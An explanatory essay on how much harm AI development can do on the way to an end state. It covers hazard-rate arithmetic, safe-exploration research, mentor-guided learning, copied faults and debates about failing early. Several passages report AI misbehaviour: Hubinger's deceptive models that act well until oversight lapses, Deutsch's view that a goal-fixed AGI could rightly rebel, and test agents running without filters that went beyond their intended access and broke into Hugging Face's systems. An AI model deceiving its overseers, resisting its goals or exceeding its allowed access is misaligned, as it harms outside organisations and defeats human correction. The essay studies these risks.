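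## If the end state is the same, how much can the harm on the way differ?

Some of the harm on the way to an end state is recoverable. If a faulty AI system injures a patient or bankrupts a company, development continues, and such harm can be added up year by year. A catastrophe that permanently ends development has to be counted separately, because it changes how likely a route is to reach the end state at all.

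### The chance of arriving

Statisticians call the chance per unit of time of such a catastrophe the hazard rate, written λ. Over a short stretch of time Δt, a society that has survived so far survives again with probability of about 1 − λΔt. To complete the route it has to survive every stretch, so the probabilities multiply:

(1 − λ₁Δt) × (1 − λ₂Δt) × (1 − λ₃Δt) × …

For a small number x, 1 − x is almost equal to e^(−x), and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. As the stretches get shorter, the product therefore becomes

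chance of arrival = exp(−∫ λ(t) dt)

The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate from the start of the route to its end. The chance of arrival depends only on this area, so it is the same for one year at 12 per cent followed by two safe years as for three years at 4 per cent. The stretches don't have to be independent, provided each λ is the hazard for a society that has survived up to then. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the same multiplication for a single AI system that acts one step at a time.

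Recoverable harm is a simple sum. If it accumulates at a rate h(t), the total is ∫ h(t) dt. Here are three routes with invented numbers:

| Route | Length | Hazard per year | Chance of arrival | Recoverable harm per year | Total recoverable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 years | 4% | 88.7% | 5 units | 15 units |
| Slow | 10 years | 1.2% | 88.7% | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Slow, with more precautions | 10 years | 0.7% | 93.2% | 1 unit | 10 units |

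The fast route and the plain slow route are equally likely to arrive because 3 years at a hazard of 4 per cent a year and 10 years at 1.2 per cent both give a total of 12 per cent. A slower route is safer only if the hazard falls by a larger factor than the time grows. Here the slow route takes ten thirds as long, so its hazard has to be below 1.2 per cent a year. Halving the hazard to 2 per cent would leave the slow route with only an 82 per cent chance of arrival, even though each year would be safer.

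The totals of 15 and 10 apply only to societies that reach the end state, because a catastrophe on the way would prevent the later harm. Weighting each year's harm by the chance of surviving until then reduces the totals to about 14.1 and 9.4.

The formulas put no limit on how much the harm can differ. Multiplying the fast route's recoverable harm by a thousand would not change the end state or the route's chance of reaching it.

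### Does waiting make the journey safer?

How much the harm can differ depends partly on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which a society runs by being in some condition, from step risks, which it runs by moving to a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk. Unless somebody deflects the asteroids, the chance that one of a given size will have hit the Earth grows each year. A step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the step takes, and the same entry suggests that AI may be the clearest example of one.

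If the fast route's 4 per cent a year were entirely a state risk, taking ten years instead of three would reduce the chance of arrival from 88.7 to 67.0 per cent. If it were entirely a step risk, spreading the step over ten years would leave the total risk unchanged and lower the hazard to 1.2 per cent a year. To lower it to 0.7 per cent, people have to use the extra time to make the step safer, for example by finding faults before release.

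Most routes would involve both. Suppose a society runs a state risk of s per year for T years and then takes a step that goes wrong with probability q:

chance of arrival = (1 − q) × exp(−sT)

Suppose q is 10 per cent, and a ten-year delay would give researchers time to reduce it. If the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the delay lowers the total risk as long as it brings q below about 9.1 per cent. If the state risk is 1 per cent a year, the delay has to bring q below about 0.5 per cent.

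The case for patience is therefore much stronger if the world without advanced AI is fairly safe. Bostrom thinks it is safe compared with the step to AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for a reading group on his book, this is a big reason he considers fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. Kenzi Amodei, whose comments appear in the summary, thought he was probably right about hardware but raised the "Great Filter" as a consideration on the other side. The Great Filter is whatever has kept the visible universe apparently empty of other civilisations. If it usually stops societies at about our stage, waiting could be more dangerous than it looks. AI seems a poor candidate for the filter, because an AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space and become visible.

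A step can also create a state risk. Building the first nuclear weapons was a step, and people have lived with the possibility of nuclear war ever since. AI could have a similar effect if the finished systems remained easy to misuse. With a remaining hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a society has a 37 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. Such a society is more accurately described as still on the route to an end state.

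### Counting the damage while a robot learns

In reinforcement learning, researchers can measure harm during training separately from the result. A system that learns by trial and error has to try some actions before it can tell whether they are dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts by flailing at random and could hit people working nearby, even if it becomes perfectly safe by the end of training.

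Safety Gym is a set of simulated environments in which robots travel to a target, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper, keep separate scores for the task and for safety. The robot earns rewards for progress on the task. It also normally incurs a cost of 1 on each time step when it does something unsafe, such as knocking over a vase, and 0 otherwise. Then

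cost rate = total cost during training / number of steps in training

They use the cost rate to compare agents whose finished behaviour meets the safety limit. If two such agents have trained for the same number of steps and do the task equally well, the one with the lower cost rate is better. The number of steps has to match because a run with half the cost rate but ten times as many steps does five times as much damage.

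A designer could try to prevent the damage by subtracting a fixed penalty from the agent's reward each time it acts unsafely. Ray and colleagues point out that a penalty that eventually produces a safe agent may not keep it safe while it learns. They prefer to set a limit on unsafe behaviour and let the algorithm adjust the penalty until the agent stays within the limit. For a self-driving car, OpenAI explains, this means choosing an acceptable collision rate and raising the penalty for collisions until the car meets that rate.

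They found these averages for the simplest of the three robots, relative to a baseline of 1 for PPO, a standard method that ignores the safety costs.

| Method | Task reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO, which recalculates the penalty at every update | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.514 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty gradually | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.278 |
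| TRPO-Lagrangian, which does the same with a different learning rule | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.274 |

CPO learned the task as well as PPO with about half the unsafe behaviour during training. The finished CPO agents also exceeded the safety limit by less, so the end states weren't quite equal. The two Lagrangian methods had almost the same cost rate, but one produced agents that were considerably better at the task, so harm during training doesn't determine the quality of the result. The averages come from only three seeds per environment, and Ray and colleagues tuned the methods by hand, so small differences mean little.

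If this robot had stayed exactly at the limit of 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000, it would have behaved unsafely 250,000 times over its ten million training steps. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so where developers train a system can affect the harm far more than which algorithm they use. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be inadequate for tasks that involve complicated interaction with people, and expected developers to move more training into the real world. They also noted that standard methods that don't store past experience or build a model of the world have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

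### Mistakes that end the learning

Harms of this kind add up because training continues after each one. A trap is a state from which the agent cannot recover, whatever it does next. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is one of the conditions of the ergodic theorem.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They studied agents that are guaranteed to do as well as possible eventually. Let V be the future reward an agent can expect from its own policy, given everything that has happened to it, and V* the reward it could expect from the best policy starting from the same position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

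V* − V → 0

with probability one in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Under one further assumption about the real environment, they proved that such an agent will sooner or later either be destroyed or become unable to bring about its own destruction. The second alternative may sound fortunate, but they call it incapacitation. Even a pen can be used to injure oneself, so a person with no means of self-harm would have lost a great many other abilities too.

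Suppose the agent has tried something a hundred times and resolves never to try it again. The proof relies on the fact that, from everything it has seen, the agent can't rule out a world in which the next attempt would bring the maximum reward for ever. In that world it would keep missing the best option, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. To guarantee asymptotic optimality in every such world, the agent has to keep trying everything in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

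Some of the things the agent tries may destroy it. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of doing so, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this upper limit is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. In the hazard formula, the area under the curve grows without limit. An agent can have some chance of surviving for ever only if its hazard shrinks fast enough, as it did for the imagined government whose risk of losing power halved with each term.

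An agent that falls into a trap still meets the definition of optimality, because V* is now the best value it can achieve from inside the trap. Anyone who judges a society only by how well it uses its remaining options could likewise mistake a ruined society for a successful one.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that no course of action in the real environment leads towards nearly perfect rewards for ever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that found such a course could safely stop exploring. But the three leading designs for asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even without it.

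The demand for optimality in every computable environment is easier to question. An agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability can decide that further exploration isn't worth it. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always pays 1/2, while another pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 1/4 chance that the date has already come and a 1/2 chance that it never will. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, and the value of a plan is the weighted average of its rewards. Trying the uncertain action once and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth

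0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from playing safe. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and still receives nothing, the chance that the date will never come rises to 102/103. A further attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops. It may miss something better, but it no longer has to risk its life for ever to find out.

The theorem means that if some mistakes are permanent, trying everything is a bad way to make sure of the best end state. It doesn't predict that AI developers will destroy themselves. Refusing all irreversible actions isn't a satisfactory alternative. As Ray and colleagues observe, that would rule out the good ones along with the bad, and a society that followed such a rule could never settle in a permanently good end state.

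### Asking someone who knows

A learner doesn't have to discover every trap itself if someone else can point them out. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act for it, and it hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

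Plaut and colleagues (2024) modeled how much help an agent needs when it never learns how risky its actions were and can only ask what a mentor would do. The agent can reuse advice in a similar situation, which raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L × d, where d is the distance between the two situations and L is a fixed number. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

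The agent in their proof fails by making many small mistakes. For example, an AI doctor might treat a million patients of 10,000 types. Each type needs one of two treatments, and knowing the right treatment for one type reveals nothing about the others. If the AI asks for advice about a hundred patients, it has to guess for nearly everyone else. If each guess carries an average 1-in-80,000 risk of an irreparable disaster, the chance of treating all million patients without a disaster is about four in a million.

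The result is more encouraging for mentors whose behaviour follows a rule simple enough for an agent to learn under ordinary conditions. For these mentors, Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm whose extra risk of catastrophe and rate of asking for help both tend to zero. It imitates the mentor as well as it can, and asks for help whenever its proposed action is unlike anything it has seen the mentor do in a similar situation.

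The number of questions could still be very large. Their upper bound for T steps grows roughly as

T^((4n + 1) / (4n + 2))

where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and slower-growing terms, a million steps would allow for 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. A supervisor who has to answer 72 per cent of the time is doing most of the work.

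*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to achieve a goal. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high rewards for ever ("Heaven") and the other to low rewards for ever ("Hell"). Without help or prior knowledge, it can't tell which is which. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that chose Hell at the start gets no credit for doing as well as it can there. Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking for help both fall to zero, even though nobody ever resets the agent.

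All these guarantees depend on how good the mentor is. A surgeon can advise a surgical robot, but no society has already developed advanced AI and can advise ours. People can consult experts about particular dangers, and they can learn from small accidents if they have time to change course before the next one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that very rapid progress would leave no time for slow trial and error, though people disagree about whether a slower pace would be safer overall.

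### Does the route matter more than the end state?

Let p be the chance of arrival, V the value of the end state and H the expected recoverable harm. A simple way to value a route is

pV − H

If two routes have the same p and arrive at the same time, pV cancels out of the comparison. The better route is then whichever does less harm, no matter how good the end state is. The route matters more in this sense only because the comparison assumes that nothing else differs.

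Suppose the slow route with more precautions did 20 units of harm instead of 10, perhaps because useful medical systems arrived later. It would do 5 units more harm than the fast route but be about 4.5 percentage points more likely to reach the end state. It would still be the better choice if the end state were worth more than about 110 units (0.045 × V > 5). The fast route does that much recoverable harm in 22 years, and a permanently good future for a whole civilisation is surely worth more than avoiding that harm.

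In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers a vastly larger V. Very advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay means the loss of a huge number of good lives. Even so, Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should maximise the chance that people eventually settle the universe, rather than the speed at which they do it.

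Suppose the good future would last a billion years and every year would be equally valuable. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total value, while raising the probability of reaching that future by one percentage point adds a hundredth of it in expectation, so the increase would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since shifted in the same direction. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to support longtermism usually mean the loss of the future rather than its delay.

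On Bostrom's view, the route still matters because the danger lies along it, and the more the end state is worth, the more important it is to reach it safely. But recoverable harm becomes comparatively trivial, which is the weak point of the calculation. If the end state's value, V, is a billion units, a one-in-a-million improvement in p, the chance of reaching it, offsets 1,000 units of harm. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so a government or company could defend almost any harm by claiming an improvement too small for anyone to check.

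The result also depends on counting distant years as much as near ones. Suppose instead that the value of the end state falls by a fraction d for each year it is delayed. Leaving recoverable harm aside, the slow route with more precautions is better than the fast one only if

0.07 + 10d < 0.12 + 3d

which means that d must be less than about 0.7 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, the fast route keeps about 84 per cent of the end state's value and the slow route only 76 per cent. A state risk that threatens both routes until they arrive would enter the calculation in exactly the same way.

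### Who bears the harm?

The 0.7 per cent threshold also applies to individuals, if d stands for a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. Two people who care only about living to see the end state should sometimes choose different routes, even if they agree about every danger. A 20-year-old with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of seeing it on the slow route with more precautions and 88 per cent on the fast one. A 70-year-old with a yearly risk of 2 per cent has a 76 per cent chance on the slow route and 84 per cent on the fast one.

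*Superintelligence 27* argues that a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people, favours speed because people alive today are likely to die within the next century and advanced technology might save them. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, just above the threshold, so with these invented hazards the two routes would be almost equally good for the present population as a whole. This assumes that the end state would abolish death. If it saved only some of the people who would otherwise die, the slower route would be better for the present population.

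The hazard is serious even to someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, a difference of 4.5 percentage points in its probability would amount to about 360 million expected deaths, and very few recoverable harms are that large.

Totals like these leave out who gets hurt. A patient killed by a faulty system in the second year gains nothing from a cure in the twentieth, and nobody can compensate her. A utilitarian would weigh her loss against other people's gains. Critics object that this treats separate people as parts of one life, in which it makes sense to accept pain now for something better later. It is easier to justify a risk to people who have agreed to it and share in the benefits, like volunteers in a drug trial, than to people who haven't agreed to it, like pedestrians near an experimental car.

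Most beneficiaries of the end state may not have been born yet, and the route affects who they will be. If AI develops differently over a decade, people take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. Defenders of the fast route therefore can't claim that its victims' suffering saved particular future people from a worse life, because most of those people would never have existed on the slow route.

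Later benefits justify harm most plausibly when people could not have had them without it. If every way of developing a cure involved some deaths, its developers can at least defend themselves by pointing to the lives it saves. They can't use that defense if another route would have produced the same cure at the same time, with the same chance of success and fewer deaths. In the first example, the fast route and the plain slow route are equally likely to reach the end state, but the fast one does 5 more units of harm, which only the seven years it saves could justify. If both routes took the same time, the end state could not justify the extra harm, provided somebody knew of the less harmful route or could have found it by looking.

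## Why might a capable system do severe damage early?

A system can do harm as soon as it can act, but its developers need time to find out how it will act. Finding out may take a week of testing, or it may take several years after release, during which the system appears to behave well. The system can do severe damage in that time for several reasons, and a developer who has dealt with one may have overlooked another.

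### Skill before judgement

An AI system could become very capable before it had learned what people would object to. Small children also have poor judgement, but they are weak and usually within reach of an adult. *Infant AI Scenario*, a short forum post, warns of an agent with "the intelligence of a god with the wisdom of a child". The post suggests starting with a system as limited as a real infant and letting its ability grow gradually.

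Judgement might come late because learning it is risky. *Possible Dangers of the Unrestricted Value Learners* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. A young AI has to learn what people value, but to do so safely it would already need to know, or at least have some rules for the search. Someone could learn a lot about how much people value their friends by threatening those friends. The post warns that a search without such rules could resemble a witch trial.

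Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a system could so easily have skill without good judgement. Even an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so a superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to work out the details by making its aims and beliefs fit together. Petersen thinks that reasoning could lead it towards ethics. He is playing devil's advocate, though, and acknowledges that a perfectly consistent agent might still want as much suffering as possible.

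His argument also concerns superintelligence, and a much less capable system could do severe damage if it controlled a power grid. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung expects that even a superintelligent system would usually keep final goals that were bad for humanity, however good its moral judgement was.

### Damage before the errors are corrected

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) takes a more hopeful view of how an AI could acquire judgement, comparing making an AGI to raising a child. He uses "AGI" only for a program that can create new explanations, and he would count such a program as a person. Most guesses are wrong at first, so a mind that learns by guessing must be able to criticise and replace its ideas, including its goals. Deutsch thinks AGIs could be as dangerous as people, for the same reasons. He would make them safe by giving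 them full rights and a place in an open society. He thinks an AGI with a fixed goal would be less creative and would be entitled to rebel.

Even if an AGI did correct its errors in this way, it might do a lot of harm first. Some people who share Deutsch's outlook, and call themselves critical rationalists after Karl Popper's philosophy, appear to accept this. In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, Eli Tyre summarised their position before arguing against it, and reported that everyone seemed to find the summary fair. According to the summary, they believe that an AI could get hung up on a set of ideas, much as people get stuck in their neuroses, and that a powerful one "might do a lot of damage before its epistemic process got unstuck", but that this is a long way from doom being the default outcome.

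The words are Tyre's, and Deutsch's essay contains no such concession. But it is a natural concession for anyone who holds the view, and making it means fully accepting the claim about transitional harm.

Tyre himself thinks the AI might stay stuck with its existing goals, because people and AIs alike can only judge a possible goal by other goals they already have. A student who plans to become a doctor may change his mind on learning what doctors earn, but nobody will persuade him to spend his life painting things orange by telling him that the world would then contain more orange things. An AI that wanted only paperclips could listen to every argument for a different goal, but it would judge each goal by whether it led to more paperclips. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that kindness and a few lectures work on children because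 children aren't blank slates, and that an AI starts with something quite unlike a child's nature.

Tyre's argument is strongest for an AI with a single goal. Critics of the argument would have a stronger case if the AI had many conflicting goals, as people do. Even then, how long the correction takes matters as much as whether it happens.

### Learning by trial

The damage a system does while it learns depends on what it can access. *Raising good robots* (Rini, 2017) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to talk like a young person by exchanging messages on Twitter. Within hours of its launch in March 2016, malicious users had taught it to praise photographs of Hitler and post ethnic slurs. Microsoft shut it down and apologised. Because Tay could only post messages, the harm was limited to offending people. A system that learned equally bad behaviour from strangers but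 could also make payments might have emptied a bank account.

Suppose a system's chance of making an error on its nth task is 1/n. Over 1,000 tasks it will make about 7.5 errors on average, most of them early. If every error costs one unit, the expected cost is 7.5 units. But suppose its owners trust it with more as it improves, so that an error on the nth task costs n units. Then each task has an expected cost of

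(1/n) × n = 1

and the total comes to 1,000 units. The errors become rarer and rarer, yet the expected harm per task never falls.

Owners don't have to extend a system's reach at that rate. They can keep it in a simulator for longer, or wait until its error rate has fallen by more than the stakes will rise. Both precautions require someone to recognise an error, which can be difficult. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that some experts took for a mistake, and went on to win. Rini points out that people don't agree on what would count as winning in morality. If a machine began to protect sofas as carefully as babies, people couldn't tell whether it had discovered something or gone badly wrong. She expects they would shut it down if they still could, as a cautious developer would.

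### One fault in many copies

Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail tends to make the others fail too. Ordinary software can fail the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within two hours, but that did not fix the machines that had already crashed.

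Copying an AGI would copy any dangerous tendencies it had. In Joseph Walker's podcast conversation *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch guessed that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and he thought people could do better with AGIs. Parents raise each child separately, so the many who turn out well can restrain the few who don't. If a company raised one AGI and made 100 million copies, the expected number of dangerous minds at that rate would still be one, but either all the copies would be dangerous or none would.

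Suppose a new kind of mind has a one in a hundred chance of turning out dangerous. If 100 million of them were brought up separately, about a million would be dangerous, and there would be 99 million others to hold them in check. If they were all copies of one mind, there would be a one per cent chance that nearly all of them were dangerous at once. Most people would accept that risk if the odds were one in 100 million, but they probably wouldn't at one in a hundred, which may be closer to the true figure.

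Deutsch argues that an AGI loses something by copying itself, because it has to share its possessions, including its hardware, with the copy. This might restrain an AGI that paid for its own hardware, but a company whose customers pay for each copy has good reason to make more. A better reply is that copies receive different inputs, so a fault with an unusual trigger will show up in a few of them first. The developer can then correct every copy with one update, provided it arrives before the fault does severe damage.

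### When action outruns correction

If harm is recoverable and accumulates steadily, the total before correction is

harm per action × actions per hour × number of copies × hours until somebody stops them

If an office assistant makes one wrong $100 payment every hour and nobody checks it for eight hours, it loses $800. If 10,000 copies each make one such payment every minute, they lose $480 million over the same period. Somebody would have to stop them all within about a twentieth of a second to keep the loss to $800.

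Irreversible actions are worse, because a correction that comes too late is useless. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) discussed models that behave well in training only because they want to get through it and pursue other aims afterwards. When someone asked what would change if the model went on learning after release, he said very little would. He argued that at some point the model will be in a position to take a catastrophic action, or a few in a row, that feedback is too slow to correct. He suggests counting everything before that point as training and everything after it as deployment.

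People can learn from a model's mistakes as long as they have time to notice and stop a catastrophic action before it does its damage. The decisive moment is when the model could first take an action that does its damage faster than people can notice and stop it, regardless of when the developer plans to release the model.

A model's record may be a poor guide to how it will behave once people can no longer correct its mistakes. A deceptive model behaves just like a sincere one until then, so even a long record of good conduct wouldn't distinguish them. A sincere model's record is better evidence, but it still comes entirely from situations in which people could have corrected a mistake.

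Hubinger's prediction depends on developers eventually giving models such opportunities, which he thinks they will have to do. They can delay the moment. A bank that holds large payments for a day makes A longer, and automatic monitoring makes C shorter. C would be infinite if an AI able to improve itself became so powerful that nobody could stop it, an older worry that Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* attributes to many researchers.

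Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker both told Walker that they found runaway self-improvement implausible. An AI has to run experiments to develop better hardware or a new medicine, and a clinical trial takes the same number of months however fast the AI thinks. This argument seems right about acquiring new abilities, but it is less reassuring about the damage a system could do with abilities it already has, since a system that can delete a hospital's records can do so without running any experiments.

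### Tests with fewer safeguards

Developers want to know what a model can do before they release it. If the model refuses to try, they learn little, so testers may switch off its refusals, give it hacking tools and encourage it to persist. Training is also risky, because a model that is still learning what it shouldn't do will sometimes do it. Engineers may therefore work for months with an unfinished model that has no filters before the public gets the finished, filtered version.

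Suppose testers ask an agent to break into an imaginary company on a supposedly closed network that someone has left connected to the internet. The agent may attack a real company while doing what the testers asked. Accidents of roughly this kind happened in 2026. Such a test could already count as deployment under Hubinger's definition, even though no customer has used the model.

Tests have some advantages over a release. There are usually fewer copies of the model, and the people watching it are looking for trouble and know how to switch it off. A fault found in a test has usually done much less damage than one found when the model is running in a million offices. The danger is that developers assume tests are harmless and so put the weakest barriers around the least predictable version of a model.

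### Defences that come after the threat

Governments and companies seldom pay for protection against something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital equipment, and rival developers will match it in six months. If hospitals start replacing the equipment when the first model appears and take two years to finish, every developer's customers will be able to exploit the flaws for eighteen months. If the hospitals had started two years earlier, they would have finished by the time the first model appeared.

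*The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* predicts that governments will have trouble keeping up once AI can do most human work. A shocking accident might get legislators' attention, but Leicht, who wrote the paper, thinks warnings about all kinds of problems will arrive at once, and officials will struggle to tell which ones matter. A shock may also come too late for a government to acquire the staff and powers it needs. He compares the moment to the building of a large dam. At Vajont in Italy in the 1960s, engineers were under pressure to ignore early warning signs, and thousands of people died.

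At Vajont, people failed to act on the warnings they had, and warnings about AI may be less clear. Leicht accepts that some of the delay is justified, because nobody yet knows enough about superintelligent systems to write detailed rules for them. He thinks most attempts to do so now will miss the point, and would rather strengthen governments' general ability to understand AI and respond to it. Some defences are similarly general. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from attacks that nobody has thought of.

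### Faults that pass to successors

Developers can use one model to write examples for the next, grade its answers and check its code. This saves a great deal of human work, but a fault in one model can pass to the next. Suppose a grading model gives high scores to confident answers because it mistakes confidence for accuracy. The next model then learns to sound confident, and if it becomes the next grader, the mistake continues after the developer retires the original. Tyre expects an AI's first inclinations to depend heavily on the environments in which developers trained it and its predecessors.

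An early fault could then do far more damage than its first appearance suggests, because each generation may have more users and more responsibility than the last. It could also affect the end state, which the other mechanisms do only if they cause enough damage to stop development.

A new model need not inherit its predecessor's faults, since developers can train it on fresh data and check its answers against facts that no model supplied. If each generation removes half of the error it inherits, as in the example used earlier for Christiano's corrigible systems, old faults soon fade. The faults most likely to survive are those that also make the checks less reliable. For example, an overconfident grader will overrate an overconfident successor, so the developer may see rising scores and conclude that the problem has gone.

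### Would it be better to fail early?

Some of developers' efforts to prevent all this might make matters worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from falling. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because a fall from four feet will only break a few bones.

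Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

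The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't take the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because they don't become more dangerous every year. The three philosophers find their conclusion highly implausible, and want anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false.

The first premise is the most doubtful. Suppose AI grows more powerful for twenty years and then development settles. A failure in year k does k² units of damage and brings everything to a stop. If the chance of failure is p in each year, the expected damage is the sum, over k from 1 to 20, of

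k² × p × (1 − p)^(k−1)

| Chance of failure each year | Chance of a failure within 20 years | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | 37.6 units |
| 10% | 87.8% | 69.6 units |
| 5% | 64.2% | 70.2 units |
| 1% | 18.2% | 24.9 units |

Halving the yearly risk from 20 to 10 per cent nearly doubles the expected damage, because it mostly postpones the failure to a year in which AI is more powerful. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent makes the expected damage lower than it was at 20 per cent, because there is usually no failure within the twenty years considered. The expected damage equals its level at 20 per cent when the yearly risk is about 1.7 per cent. Without the twenty-year limit, failure would be certain at any constant risk above zero, and every reduction that left some risk would increase the expected damage.

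It matters a great deal whether AI capabilities eventually level off. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines four ways humanity might survive AI. The first two involve plateaus, where something prevents AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They also argue that near-perfect safety requires precision, and that hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful system, by contrast, can do enormous damage more or less at random. Even if AI strengthened attack and defence equally, attack would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse it would be. These are reasons to expect trouble, but they fall well short of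 proving that failure is certain.

A second reply is that backups and emergency plans can make a failure less harmful even if it comes later, so greater power needn't mean greater damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they doubt that such measures could contain the worst disasters, because causing harm is much easier than undoing it. They do allow that measures that both prevent failures and limit the resulting damage could be a great idea.

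Another objection is that later failures count as well as the first. Imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but we should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks are bound to happen, but the decision is harder if losing the village might lead the town to defend itself. They add that AI that seems safe attracts investment, which may make the worst disaster happen sooner.

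A reader on LessWrong thought *AI Safety* had missed the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky propose, which is to pause or halt development. Halting stops AI from becoming more capable, which keeps the climber at four feet, so the third premise doesn't hold for it. Another reader accepted the criticism and admitted that their own alignment proposals were vulnerable to it.

Many people believe developers can learn from small early failures how to avoid large ones. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this view in which developers learn more from a larger failure. In their analogy, a climber without chalk has a minor fall and learns little, while with chalk she breaks an ankle and changes her approach. They answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, and that institutions may be too slow to apply what they learn. They admit they have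 no conclusive argument against someone who thinks one bad enough failure would end all climbing for good.

If small failures are enough to teach the lesson, that further supports failing early. But it also weakens the first premise, because a disaster is no longer certain if people learn how to prevent it. And an accident that kills nobody isn't a failure by the paper's definition, so developers can learn from minor accidents while doing everything they can to prevent a disaster. The argument is strongest against precautions that hide small faults without fixing them. If a filter blocks a model's obviously bad answers but doesn't fix their cause, the company may trust the model with more important work, and the first fault anyone notices will be more serious.

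## What harm have AI systems done before their release?

In 2026, AI companies discovered that models they were testing had broken into the computers of real organisations. Nobody reported a death or an injury, so these accidents fall far short of the 10,000 deaths that Cappelen and colleagues require for an event to count as a safety failure. Many people expect developers to learn from smaller accidents like these.

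### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the attack. Over a weekend, an intruder had got into part of the company's production systems, the computers that run its public service. The company could tell that the intruder was a swarm of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, but it didn't know whose they were. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

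OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must break into a program and retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. To find the limits of what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It did not intend the agents to have access to the internet or to one another.

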